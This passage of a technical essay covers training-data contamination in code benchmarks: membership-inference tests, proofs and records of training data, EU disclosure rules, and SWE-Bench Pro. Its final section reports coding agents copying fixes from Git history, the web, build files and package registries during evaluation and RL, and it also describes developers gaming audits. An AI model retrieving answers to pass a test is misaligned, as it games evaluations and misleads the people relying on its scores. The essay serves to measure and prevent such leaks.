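The weakness of this score is that some files are easy for every model. The reference-model method corrects for this by subtracting the loss of a second model, $R$:

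$$\bar{L}_M(x) - \bar{L}_R(x).$$

Suppose $M$ has a loss of 0.4 bits per token on a plain configuration file and 1.1 on an unusual algorithm. Under the loss method, the configuration file is more likely to be a training file. But if the reference model's losses are 0.4 and 1.5, subtracting them from $M$'s losses gives 0 and −0.4, and the algorithm becomes the more likely one.

The reference model should have trained on similar data that doesn't include the file. Such a model is hard to find because model developers collect much of the same public code. If both models have seen the file, the difference between their losses may be close to zero. A correction that takes less compute divides the loss by the file's size after zlib compression.

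The third main method, Min-K%, considers only the tokens that the model found most surprising. If $S$ is the $k$% of tokens with the lowest probabilities $p_t$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} -\log_2 p_t.$$

Min-K% is based on the idea that an unseen file usually contains a few names or values that the model couldn't have predicted. Suppose two ten-token snippets both have an average loss of 1 bit. In the first, every token has a loss of 1 bit. In the second, eight tokens have a loss of 0.125 bits each and two have a loss of 4.5 bits each. Average loss can't distinguish the snippets, but Min-K% with $k = 20$ averages only the two highest-loss tokens in each. The scores are 1 and 4.5, so the first snippet looks more like training data.

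The builder sets a threshold and flags every file that scores below it as seen. The true-positive rate is the share of seen files that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unseen files that it flags. Researchers often report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%. They also report the AUC, which is the probability that a random seen file scores lower than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 means the test is no better than guessing.

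### Results on GitHub code

Duan and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. The Pile has an official test set that its creators kept out of training, so the researchers could compare 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen samples from each source. They used up to 200 words of each document. The results for the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, were:

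| Method | GitHub: AUC | GitHub: true positives at 1% false positives | Wikipedia: AUC | Wikipedia: true positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.68 | 13.9% | 0.52 | 0.7% |
| Reference model | 0.56 | 0.8% | 0.58 | 0.6% |
| Min-K% | 0.68 | 14.2% | 0.52 | 0.6% |
| Loss divided by zlib size | 0.69 | 17.4% | 0.52 | 0.7% |

On Wikipedia, the methods were barely better than guessing, and most other sources gave similar results. The researchers suggest that a model trained on a huge corpus for about one pass retains little trace of most individual documents. In a separate experiment with web text, detection improved with more passes. Removing duplicates from the training data made detection harder. On GitHub code, for example, the best AUC was 0.75 for the 12-billion-parameter model trained on the original Pile and 0.69 for the one trained on a deduplicated version. Membership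 inference is therefore most likely to work on files with many copies, which are also the easiest to find by searching the corpus.

GitHub looks like an exception, but even a 17.4% detection rate isn't much use for checking individual files. If a model has seen 100 of 2,000 test files, this test would correctly flag about 17 of them and wrongly flag 19 of the other 1,900. More than half of the flagged files would be false alarms, and 83 seen files would stay in the set.

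The GitHub result may also be misleading. Before the experiment, Duan and colleagues removed unseen samples if more than 80% of their 13-word sequences occurred in the training data. This had little effect on most sources, but ordinary code overlaps so much that many typical GitHub files were removed. The remaining files included some unusual ones, such as a page of Burmese text from a language-resources repository. A model predicts such files badly because they are unusual, so the test could separate many of them from the training files without detecting memorization.

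The researchers tested this idea by limiting the unseen GitHub samples to those in which at most 20% of the seven-word sequences occurred in the training data. The AUC of the zlib method rose from 0.69 to 0.91, with the same model and the same seen files. The AUC of the reference-model method rose only from 0.56 to 0.62, probably because the reference model also predicted the unusual files poorly.

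If copies have been removed from a test set, as advised earlier, the remaining files will tend to be unusual and so have a higher loss than typical training files. A membership test may then suggest that the model hasn't seen them, even if it has.

### Why boilerplate looks familiar

Tests also commonly flag files that the model has never seen. On average, 76.9% of the seven-word sequences in an unseen GitHub file occur in the Pile's training data, compared with 32.5% for Wikipedia. Licence notices, import lines, HTML tags and standard function definitions recur in so many projects that a model can predict them, so a short unseen file made up mostly of such text can have a very low loss.

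Builders can reduce this problem by leaving licence notices and generated passages out of the score and concentrating on comments, unusual names and text strings. This fits Allamanis's finding that copies helped a model most with identifiers. Correctly predicting a common identifier such as `index` is weak evidence that a model has seen the file, but a model that correctly predicts a project's made-up names from little context has probably seen them before.

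Near-duplicates make the results harder to interpret. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that tests frequently flag unseen items that closely resemble a training item. They argue that the tests can identify a group of similar items that the model memorised, but not which member of the group was in the training data. This is a serious problem for someone trying to prove that a company used a particular file. It matters less to a test builder, who would usually want to remove a close copy of a training file anyway.

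Tests can miss altered copies of texts that a model has seen. Duan and colleagues replaced random words in texts that Pythia had trained on with other random words. Even a single replacement was usually enough to prevent a confident detection. Paraphrases by GPT-4 rarely triggered the tests either. These experiments used ordinary text, not code, but a copy of a file with a few odd changes might escape detection in the same way.

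### When the texts give away their own age

Pythia is convenient for evaluating these tests because its training data, the Pile, has a proper test set. For other models, researchers have often treated texts from before the training cutoff as seen and texts from after it as unseen. The two groups then also differ in age, so a test can succeed by detecting age rather than whether the model saw the text.

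*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested simple classifiers that used only the texts and had no access to the model. In a fair comparison, such classifiers should do no better than guessing, but they beat the best reported membership test on all eight published datasets the paper examined.

On WikiMIA, a dataset of Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and after 2023, the best test caught 43.2% of the seen texts at a 5% false-positive rate. Checking only whether a text mentioned any date from 2023 or later caught 52.3%, and a classifier based on which words each text contained caught 94.7%.

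More careful datasets had subtler flaws. One research group compared books that Project Gutenberg, an online library, had added before and after February 2019, and limited both sets to books originally published between 1850 and 1910. But the library had changed its standard preface in the meantime, for example by replacing links that ended in ".htm" with ones that ended in ".html". Das and colleagues used such details to identify 55.1% of the seen books at a 1% false-positive rate, while the best membership test had identified 18.8%. Even when the same research group later compared scientific papers from two consecutive months, words linked to current research topics made it slightly easier to tell them apart.

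None of the eight datasets consists of code, but code files contain similar clues to their approximate age, such as copyright years, library versions and new language features. Newer files are also more likely to be written by AI.

The age difference also leads to badly chosen thresholds. Duan and colleagues set thresholds that wrongly flagged only 1% of Wikipedia articles created after Pythia's training data ended. The same thresholds wrongly flagged between 7.5% and 10.3% of unseen articles from the same period as the training data. A builder who used new code to set a threshold for old code could likewise discard many good test files.

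Blind classifiers are therefore a useful check on any membership test. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) tests one on GitHub code for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The blind classifier had an AUC of 0.79, close to the 0.85 of the best membership tests. But at a 1% false-positive rate, it identified none of the seen files, while the loss method identified 37% and the paper's own method up to 60%. Some of these detections may reflect real memorisation. The blind classifier may also have been poor at confident predictions, so one designed for low false-positive rates would be worth trying, as Das and colleagues did.

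### Dataset inference

If one file gives too weak a signal, the builder can test many files together. Dataset inference compares a model's average score on a set of suspect files with its average on similar files that the model can't have seen. This tests whether the model trained on the set as a whole, not on any particular file.

Suppose training on a file lowers its score by 0.1 standard deviations. This is far too little to tell whether the model has seen a single file. But if the files are independent, the difference between the averages of 2,000 suspect files and 2,000 comparison files has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/2000}$, or about 0.03 standard deviations. The effect would be more than three standard errors, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

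Pooling also makes every other difference between the groups easier to detect. If the comparison files are 0.1 standard deviations harder because they are newer, the result will look exactly as it would if the model had seen the other files. Adding more files makes the measurement more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

The best comparison files come from a random split made before publication. For example, a company with 4,000 private files could choose 2,000 at random, publish them and keep the rest private. If a later model predicts the published half significantly better, age and style can't explain the difference. Nobody made such a split for code already on GitHub. The usual substitutes, such as unpublished drafts or newer files from the same project, may differ from the published files in quality or age.

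### Why the false-positive rate is hard to establish

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that the problem goes deeper than poorly chosen comparison files. To know how often a test would wrongly flag a file $x$, we need to know how the same model would have behaved without it. If $D_0$ is the training data without the file, $T(f,x)$ is the score that a model $f$ gives it, and $S$ is the range of scores that count as a detection, the false-positive rate is

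$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}[\,T(f,x) \in S\,].$$

The probability is over repeated training runs on $D_0$, so measuring it would require training the model many times without the file, which would take far too much compute for a large model. Outsiders also don't know what else is in the training data.

The false-positive rate for a file is how often models trained without it would still get a low loss on it. Researchers estimate this rate by testing one model on many other unseen files, but that measures a different quantity. Suppose that half of all training runs without a file called parser.py would produce a low loss on it by chance, while every other unseen file always gets a high loss. The estimate from the other files would be zero, but the true rate for parser.py would be 50%.

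Choosing files from just before and just after the training cutoff reduces the age difference. But the stated cutoff may be wrong, or the developer may have crawled a particular site long before it, so the model may not have seen the earlier files either. Even if the test works, its result is weak evidence about older files, which have had more time to spread and are more likely to be memorised.

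Zhang and colleagues also object to a version of dataset inference that Maini and colleagues proposed in 2024, in which an author compares a published text with unpublished drafts. They point out that publishing a text affects what other people write. In their example, J. K. Rowling picks Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also includes "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign the real name a higher probability, because the web is full of articles about Harry Potter.

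Thousands of projects call a popular library's functions, and tutorials explain them. A model could learn the library's names from this material and predict its source files unusually well without having seen them. This is a false positive if the question is whether the model trained on the files. But it may still concern a test builder, since the model has an advantage it wouldn't have on an obscure project.

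### Tests with a better-founded error rate

The false-positive rate is easy to calculate if the builder puts something random in a file before publishing it, such as a nine-digit number in a comment. Later, the builder measures the model's loss on that number and on 999 others drawn in the same way, and ranks all 1,000 by loss. If the model never saw the published number, that number is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that it is among the $k$ lowest of $n$ losses is then at most $k/n$, so a test that flags the file when its number is among the 10 lowest of 1,000 has a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

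This works because nobody else has a reason to write about the number, so the model is unlikely to learn it from another source. Watermarking, which hides a random statistical pattern in the choice of words, relies on the same principle. Neither method helps with files that are already public.

For those files, Zhang and colleagues recommend a recall test, which tries to extract the text from the model. They cite three rules of thumb: the quoted passage should be long, such as 50 tokens, it should be hard to predict, and the prompt should contain little of it. Choosing a passage that is hard to predict is essential for code. If a model that had never seen a passage gave each correct token a probability of 0.98, as it might for boilerplate, it would reproduce 50 tokens in a row about 36% of the time. At an average probability of 0.5, typical of less predictable code, the chance would be less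 than one in a quadrillion.

The builder can estimate these probabilities with an open model released before the code became public. An older model is usually weaker, so it will assign the passage a somewhat lower probability than a newer model that hadn't seen it would. This difference hardly matters when the gap is as large as in this example, but it can matter a great deal for a short patch. That is why Gemini's exact line numbers are better evidence than GPT-5.2's two plausible lines.

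## What it would take to show that a file was absent

When Gemini reproduced a Django fix with the correct line numbers, that one answer showed that it had almost certainly seen the fix. No single answer could show that a model hasn't seen a file. To establish that, a builder has to know everything the model trained on at every stage and rule out every form the file could have taken. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) leaves to future research how to verify that a given sample was not used in training.

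Failing to get a file out of a model doesn't show that the file was absent from its training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can memorise a text without ever repeating it. The paper also cites evidence that models can produce specific passages word for word without having trained on them.

A model can't have trained on code written after its developer published the weights, or on code that never left its owner's computers. For any other code, the builder has to accept evidence that falls short of proof, and should first decide exactly what needs to be absent.

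### Four kinds of absence

If a builder searches a training corpus for parser.py and finds no file with the same hash, the model may still have trained on an older version, a tutorial that quotes half the file, or documentation that explains its functions.

| What is absent | What the training data must not contain | Which evaluations need it |
|---|---|---|
| The file | An identical copy | All |
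| Near-copies | Other versions, or copies with edits such as renamed variables | All |
| Fragments | Passages pasted into other files, tutorials or forum answers | Raw-file tests, at least for the passages that count towards the score; repository tasks, for the code that the fix changes |
| Descriptions | Issues, release notes or discussions that explain the code or the fix | Repository tasks |

Descriptions of code matter less for raw files than for repository tasks. Documentation may reveal a function's name and parameters, but the model still has to predict the code itself. In a repository task, a release note that explains the fix may be enough for the model to solve it, as the `edit_only` example suggests.

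Asking whether a very short file was absent hardly makes sense, because the same three-line start-up file is in every large code corpus, whoever wrote this copy. Shen and colleagues likewise point out that, in any search for a document, what counts as overlap depends on how long and distinctive the text is.

Builders should state which kind of absence they checked for. Katzy and colleagues call The Heap "contamination-free", but they compared only whole files and acknowledge that smaller duplicated passages could be a problem. Even so, they did more than most researchers. A study they cite found that only 10% of investigations involving language models had removed overlaps with the training data.

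### How little a failed test proves

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model saw a given file, and a membership test flags 20% of seen files and wrongly flags 5% of unseen ones. Out of 1,000 such files, the model saw 300, and the test flags 60 of them. It also flags 35 of the 700 unseen files. The model saw 240 of the 905 files that pass, so passing the test lowers the probability that the model saw a file only from 30% to about 27%.

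In general, if $\pi$ is the initial probability, $t$ the true-positive rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$P(\text{seen} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi(1-t)}{\pi(1-t) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

A positive result is more informative. The model saw 60 of the 95 flagged files, so a flag raises the probability that the model saw a file from 30% to 63%. For a negative result to lower that probability from 30% to 1%, the test would have to flag about 98% of seen files at the same false-positive rate, and no membership test for code comes close to that.

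Most membership tests use the same token probabilities, so a file that left little trace in the model will probably pass all of them. Running more tests therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In that case, passing five such tests would lower the probability that the file was in the training data to about 15%.

### A bound for the whole set

We can say more about a whole test set than about any one file. Suppose the model saw a share $c$ of the files, and a check finds a fraction $q$ of the files that it saw. A randomly chosen file then produces a match with probability $cq$, and the probability that $n$ such files produce no match is

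$$(1-cq)^n \approx e^{-ncq}.$$

This falls below 5% when $ncq$ exceeds about 3, because $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$. So if the builder checks $n$ random files and finds no match, we can say with 95% confidence that

$$c < \frac{3}{nq}.$$

If a check finds half of all contaminated files ($q = 0.5$) and flags none of the 600 tested, the contaminated share is below 1%. That bound rises to 5% if the check finds a tenth of them and to 25% if it finds one in fifty, so a clean result can be reassuring or nearly worthless depending on $q$.

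The formula also assumes that the files are independent. Six hundred files from 60 repositories count as fewer than 600 independent files, for the reasons given when we calculated standard errors. The builder also has to report every match. If they find one copy, delete it and report a clean sample of 600, the bound will be too low. With one match, the correct bound is about $4.7/(nq)$, or 1.6% in the first example.

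This sampling approach suits slow checks, such as having a programmer compare each test file with its closest matches. If the check is fast, it's better to run it on every file and remove the copies it finds. The number removed then gives an estimate of the number left. If a search with $q = 0.9$ finds 90 copies, there were probably about 100 in total, so about 10 remain. If $q$ is only 0.5, the same 90 finds would mean that about 90 remain.

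### Measuring what a check misses

For an open corpus, the builder can measure $q$ directly, for example by taking 200 random files from the corpus and altering them as programmers do when they copy code. If the search matches 150 of the altered files to their originals, $q$ is about 0.75. This covers only the kinds of alteration the builder thought of, so the real figure may be lower. A builder using a membership test can run it on files known to be in the training data and count how many it flags, as Duan and colleagues did with Pythia.

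For a closed corpus, the builder has no list of files that were certainly in the training data. Reusing the detection rate $q$ from Pythia would be risky, because the closed model is probably much larger and was trained differently. Estimating $q$ from famous files that any model developer would have collected, such as parts of the Linux kernel, would give too high a value, because these files have many more copies than an ordinary file and are easier to detect. The test set would then look cleaner than it is.

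### Sources of assurance

A builder who can't access a closed corpus has to rely on someone who can, or on a record that the developer can't easily fake.

| Source | What it can establish | Whom or what one must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Search of a fully released corpus | The released data contains no copies of the kinds searched for | The developer, to have released everything |
| Developer's statement | What the developer reports having checked | The developer |
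| EU public summary | The main sources and types of data | The developer; the regulator doesn't check individual works |
| Audit inside the developer | The data shown to the auditor contains no copies | The auditor, and the developer to have shown everything |
| Proof-of-training-data | The declared data accounts for the weights, apart from small additions | A verifier with access to the data, code and weights |
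| Signed record of every training step | The recorded batches contain no exact passage from the file | The recording software and its random checks |

A released corpus is the best of these, because anyone can repeat the search with a better method. The release has to include the data from later training stages too, as Olmo 3's did. Pythia's release also includes the exact order of the training data and many intermediate versions of the model, so outsiders can rerun a short stretch of training and check whether the released data produces the next version from the one before it.

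A developer's statement is stronger evidence if it is specific. "We removed benchmark data" could mean an exact search for a few well-known test sets in one part of the corpus. A useful statement would include the training stages searched, the search method, the threshold, the date, whether the search covered AI-written training data, and the number of matches. A developer who found matches and removed them has at least shown that the search works. Trying to remove the files' content after training is not enough, because unlearning, which tries to delete information from a finished model, doesn't guarantee any change in its output, as Shen and colleagues note.

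The builder could also submit particular files to the developer and ask whether they are in the training data, which Shen and colleagues call membership access. No current policy requires developers to offer it, and an outsider couldn't verify the answers without seeing the data.

### The EU's public summaries

The closest thing to a legal duty of disclosure is in the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. They must use a template from the AI Office, which supervises these models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. Providers must name large public datasets, describe their web crawlers and say when they collected the data. They must also list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped,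 ranked by amount of content, or fewer for small companies.

A developer's training-data summary can help to show that a file was probably present, but it can't show that one was absent. If the summary lists The Stack, a builder can search that dataset for the test files. If the collection period ends later than the stated training cutoff, the builder knows to choose newer code. But the list of domains has a single entry for all of github.com, so the builder can't tell which repositories the developer used. The template doesn't require developers to list specific works, and it gives the amount of data only in very broad ranges. The Commission also states that the AI Office will not check "whether specific content has been used or not".

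The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before the duty took effect. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports many more by the start of enforcement, though the lab found them very hard to locate. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

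OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a single description of the types and quantities of data for GPT-6 Astra and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Someone testing a later release can't tell from that description what data OpenAI added between releases.

California's law AB 2013 also requires developers to publish a description of their training data. Shen and colleagues consider it weaker because it sets no standard format, assigns enforcement to no agency, and caps penalties at $2,500 per violation.

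### An audit inside the developer

An auditor with access to the training data could run the same searches as on an open corpus. The developer wouldn't have to publish anything, and the builder would learn which test files to drop.

An auditor can't easily know whether they have seen all the training data. Shen and colleagues distinguish between checking that the disclosed data was used and checking that nothing else was. The second is much harder, because an auditor who doesn't know what is missing doesn't know what to test for. Even an honest developer can leave data out, since a team that fine-tunes the model may have its own collection of repository tasks that nobody thought to include.

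It also matters whether the developer knew the test files before training the model. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a developer who knows the audit data in advance can choose training data that makes a model pass a cryptographic audit of its accuracy or fairness. One such model had a certified accuracy of over 99% on the audit data but scored below 30% on new samples of the same kind. The cryptography worked correctly, but it certified the model's behaviour only on data the developer had prepared for.

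One proposed remedy is to use audit data that is independent of both the model and its training data. In a contamination audit, the developer could publish a commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of the corpus without revealing them, before receiving the test files. A developer who received the files first could delete exact copies of them from the version of the corpus it shows the auditor.

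### Proof-of-training-data

A commitment fixes what the developer showed the auditor, but the model may have trained on something else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this gap with proof-of-training-data, in which the developer gives a trusted verifier a transcript of the training run. The transcript contains the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved during training).

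The verifier then retrains the model from one checkpoint to the next on the declared data and compares the result with the saved weights. Hardware introduces small random differences, so the two never match exactly and the verifier allows some tolerance. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original training, so the verifier repeats only a few segments and checks the rest with tests that need less compute.

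One of these tests uses the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting data it has just trained on. If the developer made up a checkpoint, this improvement will be missing. Another check makes it hard to find a false dataset that would lead to the same weights. The developer has to derive the run's random seed from the data itself:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big).$$

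Here $H$ is a cryptographic hash, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the training items, $\circ$ joins the hashes, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a short random number that the developer chooses. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later changes one character of any item, the seed changes and the declared order no longer matches the checkpoints.

This matters because researchers had found ways to forge training records. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes the apparent contradiction that the same model both was and was not trained on certain examples. Fixing the starting weights also prevents a simpler trick that *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out, training on private data first and presenting the result as the starting point.

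When 1% of the data is sampled, the tests that don't require retraining use about 1.3% as much compute as the training run. But they can't find data that the developer added secretly, because the verifier doesn't know what to look for. Only retraining can reveal it. In an experiment with a small GPT-2 model, retraining revealed an extra 5% of GitHub code in one of the run's 18 segments, or about 25 million tokens in a segment of about 490 million. A test set of 2,000 files of 4,000 bytes each has fewer than 3 million tokens. Choi and colleagues state that a check using a practical amount of compute will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few items.

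A test builder has one advantage over the verifier in that experiment because the builder knows exactly which files to look for. With access to the checkpoints, the builder could measure the loss on the test files at each one. If that loss dropped suddenly between two checkpoints and the loss on similar files did not, this would suggest that the model had trained on the test set between those checkpoints. This membership test would have a much better comparison than most, but it would still work poorly for single files.

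### A signed record of every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a record for answering questions about individual passages. A program runs alongside training and writes an entry for each weight update. Each entry contains short fingerprints of the data batch, the optimizer's internal state, and the weights before and after the update. The program signs each entry and includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can later remove or change an entry without breaking the chain.

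To make the data searchable, the program hashes every run of, say, 32 tokens in the batch. It uses a rolling hash, which is quick to update from one run to the next. Suppose each run is three tokens long and the tokens are numbered 4, 7, 2 and 5. The first run could have the value 472. To get the next value, the program drops the 4, multiplies the remaining 72 by ten and adds 5, which gives 725. Real hashes use much larger numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a large prime.

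To check parser.py, a builder would split it into tokens with the model's tokenizer, hash every 32-token window and look for the hashes in the record. If none of them is there, no recorded batch contained an unchanged passage of 32 tokens or more from the file. Matches need a closer look, because a licence notice alone would produce many.

This evidence is only as reliable as the training record. A developer could declare one batch and train on another, so after the developer has committed to the result, the program repeats a random 1% of updates and compares the outcomes with the recorded fingerprints. A verifier later checks the signatures, the links between entries and the outcomes of the repeated updates, and confirms that the final model matches the record. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, training with recording took at most 1.19 times as long in the main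 setup. Earlier cryptographic methods were far slower. Leading models are much larger than 2 billion parameters, so it isn't yet clear how much recording would slow their training.

The random checks reliably catch cheating that spans many updates. If the developer falsifies 300 updates, the chance that none of them is checked is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. (Our bound of $3/(nq)$ follows from the same rule.) But with batches as large as those of Choi and colleagues, a test set of 3 million tokens fits into about six updates, and the chance that none of the six is checked is 94%. To have a 95% chance of checking at least one of them, the program would have to repeat about 39% of all updates.

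I think the record can still be useful to test builders. Most contamination is probably accidental, and a developer who doesn't know that a test file is in the corpus has no reason to falsify the batch that contains it. An honest record would reveal the file. Test builders also have to trust the recording program, which runs on the developer's machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or modify it.

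### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs can reduce the need for this trust by letting a verifier confirm that a statement is true without seeing the private data behind it. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), such a proof can certify that the developer carried out every training step on the committed data and weights. Fine-tuning is the natural place to start because it can leave most of the model unchanged, which reduces the computation the proof needs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a system in which swapping in a forbidden example makes the proof fail. However, the proof certifies only the fine-tuning, so a test builder could receive a valid proof even if the test files were in the original model's pretraining data.

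*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) describes a proof that a developer ran the Min-K% membership test correctly on a secret model. The proof rules out a faked result, but it doesn't make the test any better at detecting files the model was trained on.

### What a perfect record would leave open

Even a complete and accurate record can miss information that reached the model in another form. Because the record matches only exact passages, a heavily edited copy of parser.py might not match at all. The public record contains only hashes, so only someone with access to the data itself could use the better search methods described earlier.

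Synthetic data makes absence harder to show. Suppose a developer uses an older model to write programming exercises for training a new one, and the older model has memorised parser.py. It writes an exercise with the same logic under new names. The record correctly shows that parser.py wasn't in any of the new model's batches. To find the connection, the builder would have to search the exercises by meaning, then find out what the older model had trained on, and perhaps do the same for the model before that. The EU's template requires providers to name the general-purpose models that wrote their synthetic data, so a builder may at least learn which models to check.

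Information could also enter through the training program, not just the data. For example, a developer could hide a test file in the code that updates the weights. Liu and Sharma limit the size of that code for this reason.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards, raises a further problem for repository tasks. Choi and colleagues exclude it from their method because nobody knows the training data in advance. A step-by-step record could store the model's attempts, but the tests that decide the reward may never appear in them. If those tests are the ones in the benchmark, the model learns to pass them without seeing their code, and a search of the record for the test files would find nothing.

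## Keeping a test set unseen after it is built

A test set that no model has seen today may be in the training data of next year's models. If the builder publishes the files, crawlers can collect them, and people can copy them elsewhere, as happened with QuixBugs. Users also discuss the tasks and share their agents' logs. These logs help others check a result, but the log of a successful attempt contains a working solution.

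Running the test can expose it too. A builder can run an open-weight model on their own machines, but testing a model on a company's servers means sending the company the test material. In a raw-file test, the company gets the full text of every file. In a repository task, it gets the issue and any code the agent opens, but not the hidden tests. Whether this material ends up in later training data depends on the company's rules and how well it follows them, which the builder usually can't check.

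An agent can also find the answer during the test by searching the web or the project's Git history. The score is then misleading even if the model never trained on the task.

### The three parts of SWE-Bench Pro

The company Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro from both public and private code. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, which they divided into three parts:

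| Part | Tasks | Repositories | Are the tasks public? | Is the code public? | Does Scale publish scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 copyleft projects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other copyleft projects | No | Yes | No |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 from startups | No | No | Yes |

The average gold patch changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, about three times as many lines as in SWE-bench. People rewrote each issue and listed the requirements that the hidden tests check.

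Scale calls the second part "held-out" because it keeps the tasks private. The projects are public, so a model may have trained on the fixed code without seeing the tasks. The launch announcement, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), nevertheless states that models haven't trained on any of the benchmark's code, because copyleft licences make model developers likely to exclude it. That is doubtful for the 23 copyleft projects, since a lot of copyleft code has been found in open corpora. Only the startups' code was private when Scale built the benchmark.

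Models do worse on the commercial part:

| Model | Public part | Commercial part | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

The first two rows come from Deng and colleagues. The others come from Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, which copied them from Scale's leaderboards in September 2026.

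Scale AI treats the commercial scores as a measure of true generalisation, but startup code may simply be harder to work with. The choice of projects also adds a lot of chance variation. Deng and colleagues found that no model solved more than 10% of the tasks in some repositories, while some models solved over half in others. Suppose success rates vary between repositories with a standard deviation of 15 points. The difference between the averages of 11 and 18 repositories then has a standard error of

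$$15\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{11}+\tfrac{1}{18}} \approx 5.7 \text{ points}.$$

A gap of 5 points could easily be chance, but chance would not easily explain GPT-5.4's gap of 15.7 points, which is 10.9 points larger than Claude Opus 4.6's on the same tasks. Harder code alone would explain the difference between the models only if it was especially hard for GPT-5.4. Exposure to the public projects might explain it, but the evidence is weak because the margin of error is around 10 points.

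Some apparent gaps come from different run limits. On Scale's leaderboards, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 42.7% on the public part and 9.1% on the commercial part. The public score comes from runs with up to 250 turns (steps in which the agent acts and sees the result) and no cost limit. With a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task, the same model scored 17.6% on the public part.

The held-out part would allow a better comparison because its projects and tasks are of the same kind as the public ones. A model that had gained from seeing the published tasks should do better on the public part than on the held-out part. However, Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, states that the held-out results will not appear on the public leaderboards.

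### Answers found during the test

Some benchmarks shipped their containers with the project's full Git history, including the commit that fixed the bug. An agent with internet access can also find the merged fix on GitHub.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often agents retrieve the fix by having a model read the logs of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at all 731 public tasks. The agent found the fix on the web in 57% of the attempts and searched the Git history for it in 9%. It retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts.

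Jain then removed the history and blocked the internet except for package downloads. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point. Jain works for Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and has its own private benchmark, so the company has an interest in showing that public benchmarks are unreliable. But Cursor also makes Composer, which had the largest drop.

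Agents often copied answers they didn't need. Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in successful attempts at about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell only 14 points when the environment was closed, so it could probably have solved about three quarters of those tasks unaided. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for an unnamed frontier model that had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. The other 114 make up about 16% of the benchmark. Rerunning the tasks in a closed environment therefore measures the effect of copying better than counting copied answers does, although blocking the internet also cuts agents off from documentation they might legitimately use.

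The problem extends beyond SWE-Bench Pro. The coding-model developer Poolside found that all four agent benchmarks in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) exposed answers through Git history or web search. The leak can also affect training. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model tried to look up later commits during reinforcement learning in SWE-bench containers where the leak had not been fixed.

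The usual remedy is to replace the project's history with a single commit and restore the original only for grading. This is necessary but not enough, as *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that agents also recovered code from build files and from second copies of the source. The researchers had to remove those copies, as well as installed versions of the project.

Blocking particular websites also leaves gaps. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) blocked five GitHub addresses for its own runs, but warns in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that stronger models may find other ways around the restrictions. A package registry can also expose the answer if it offers a later release of the same project.

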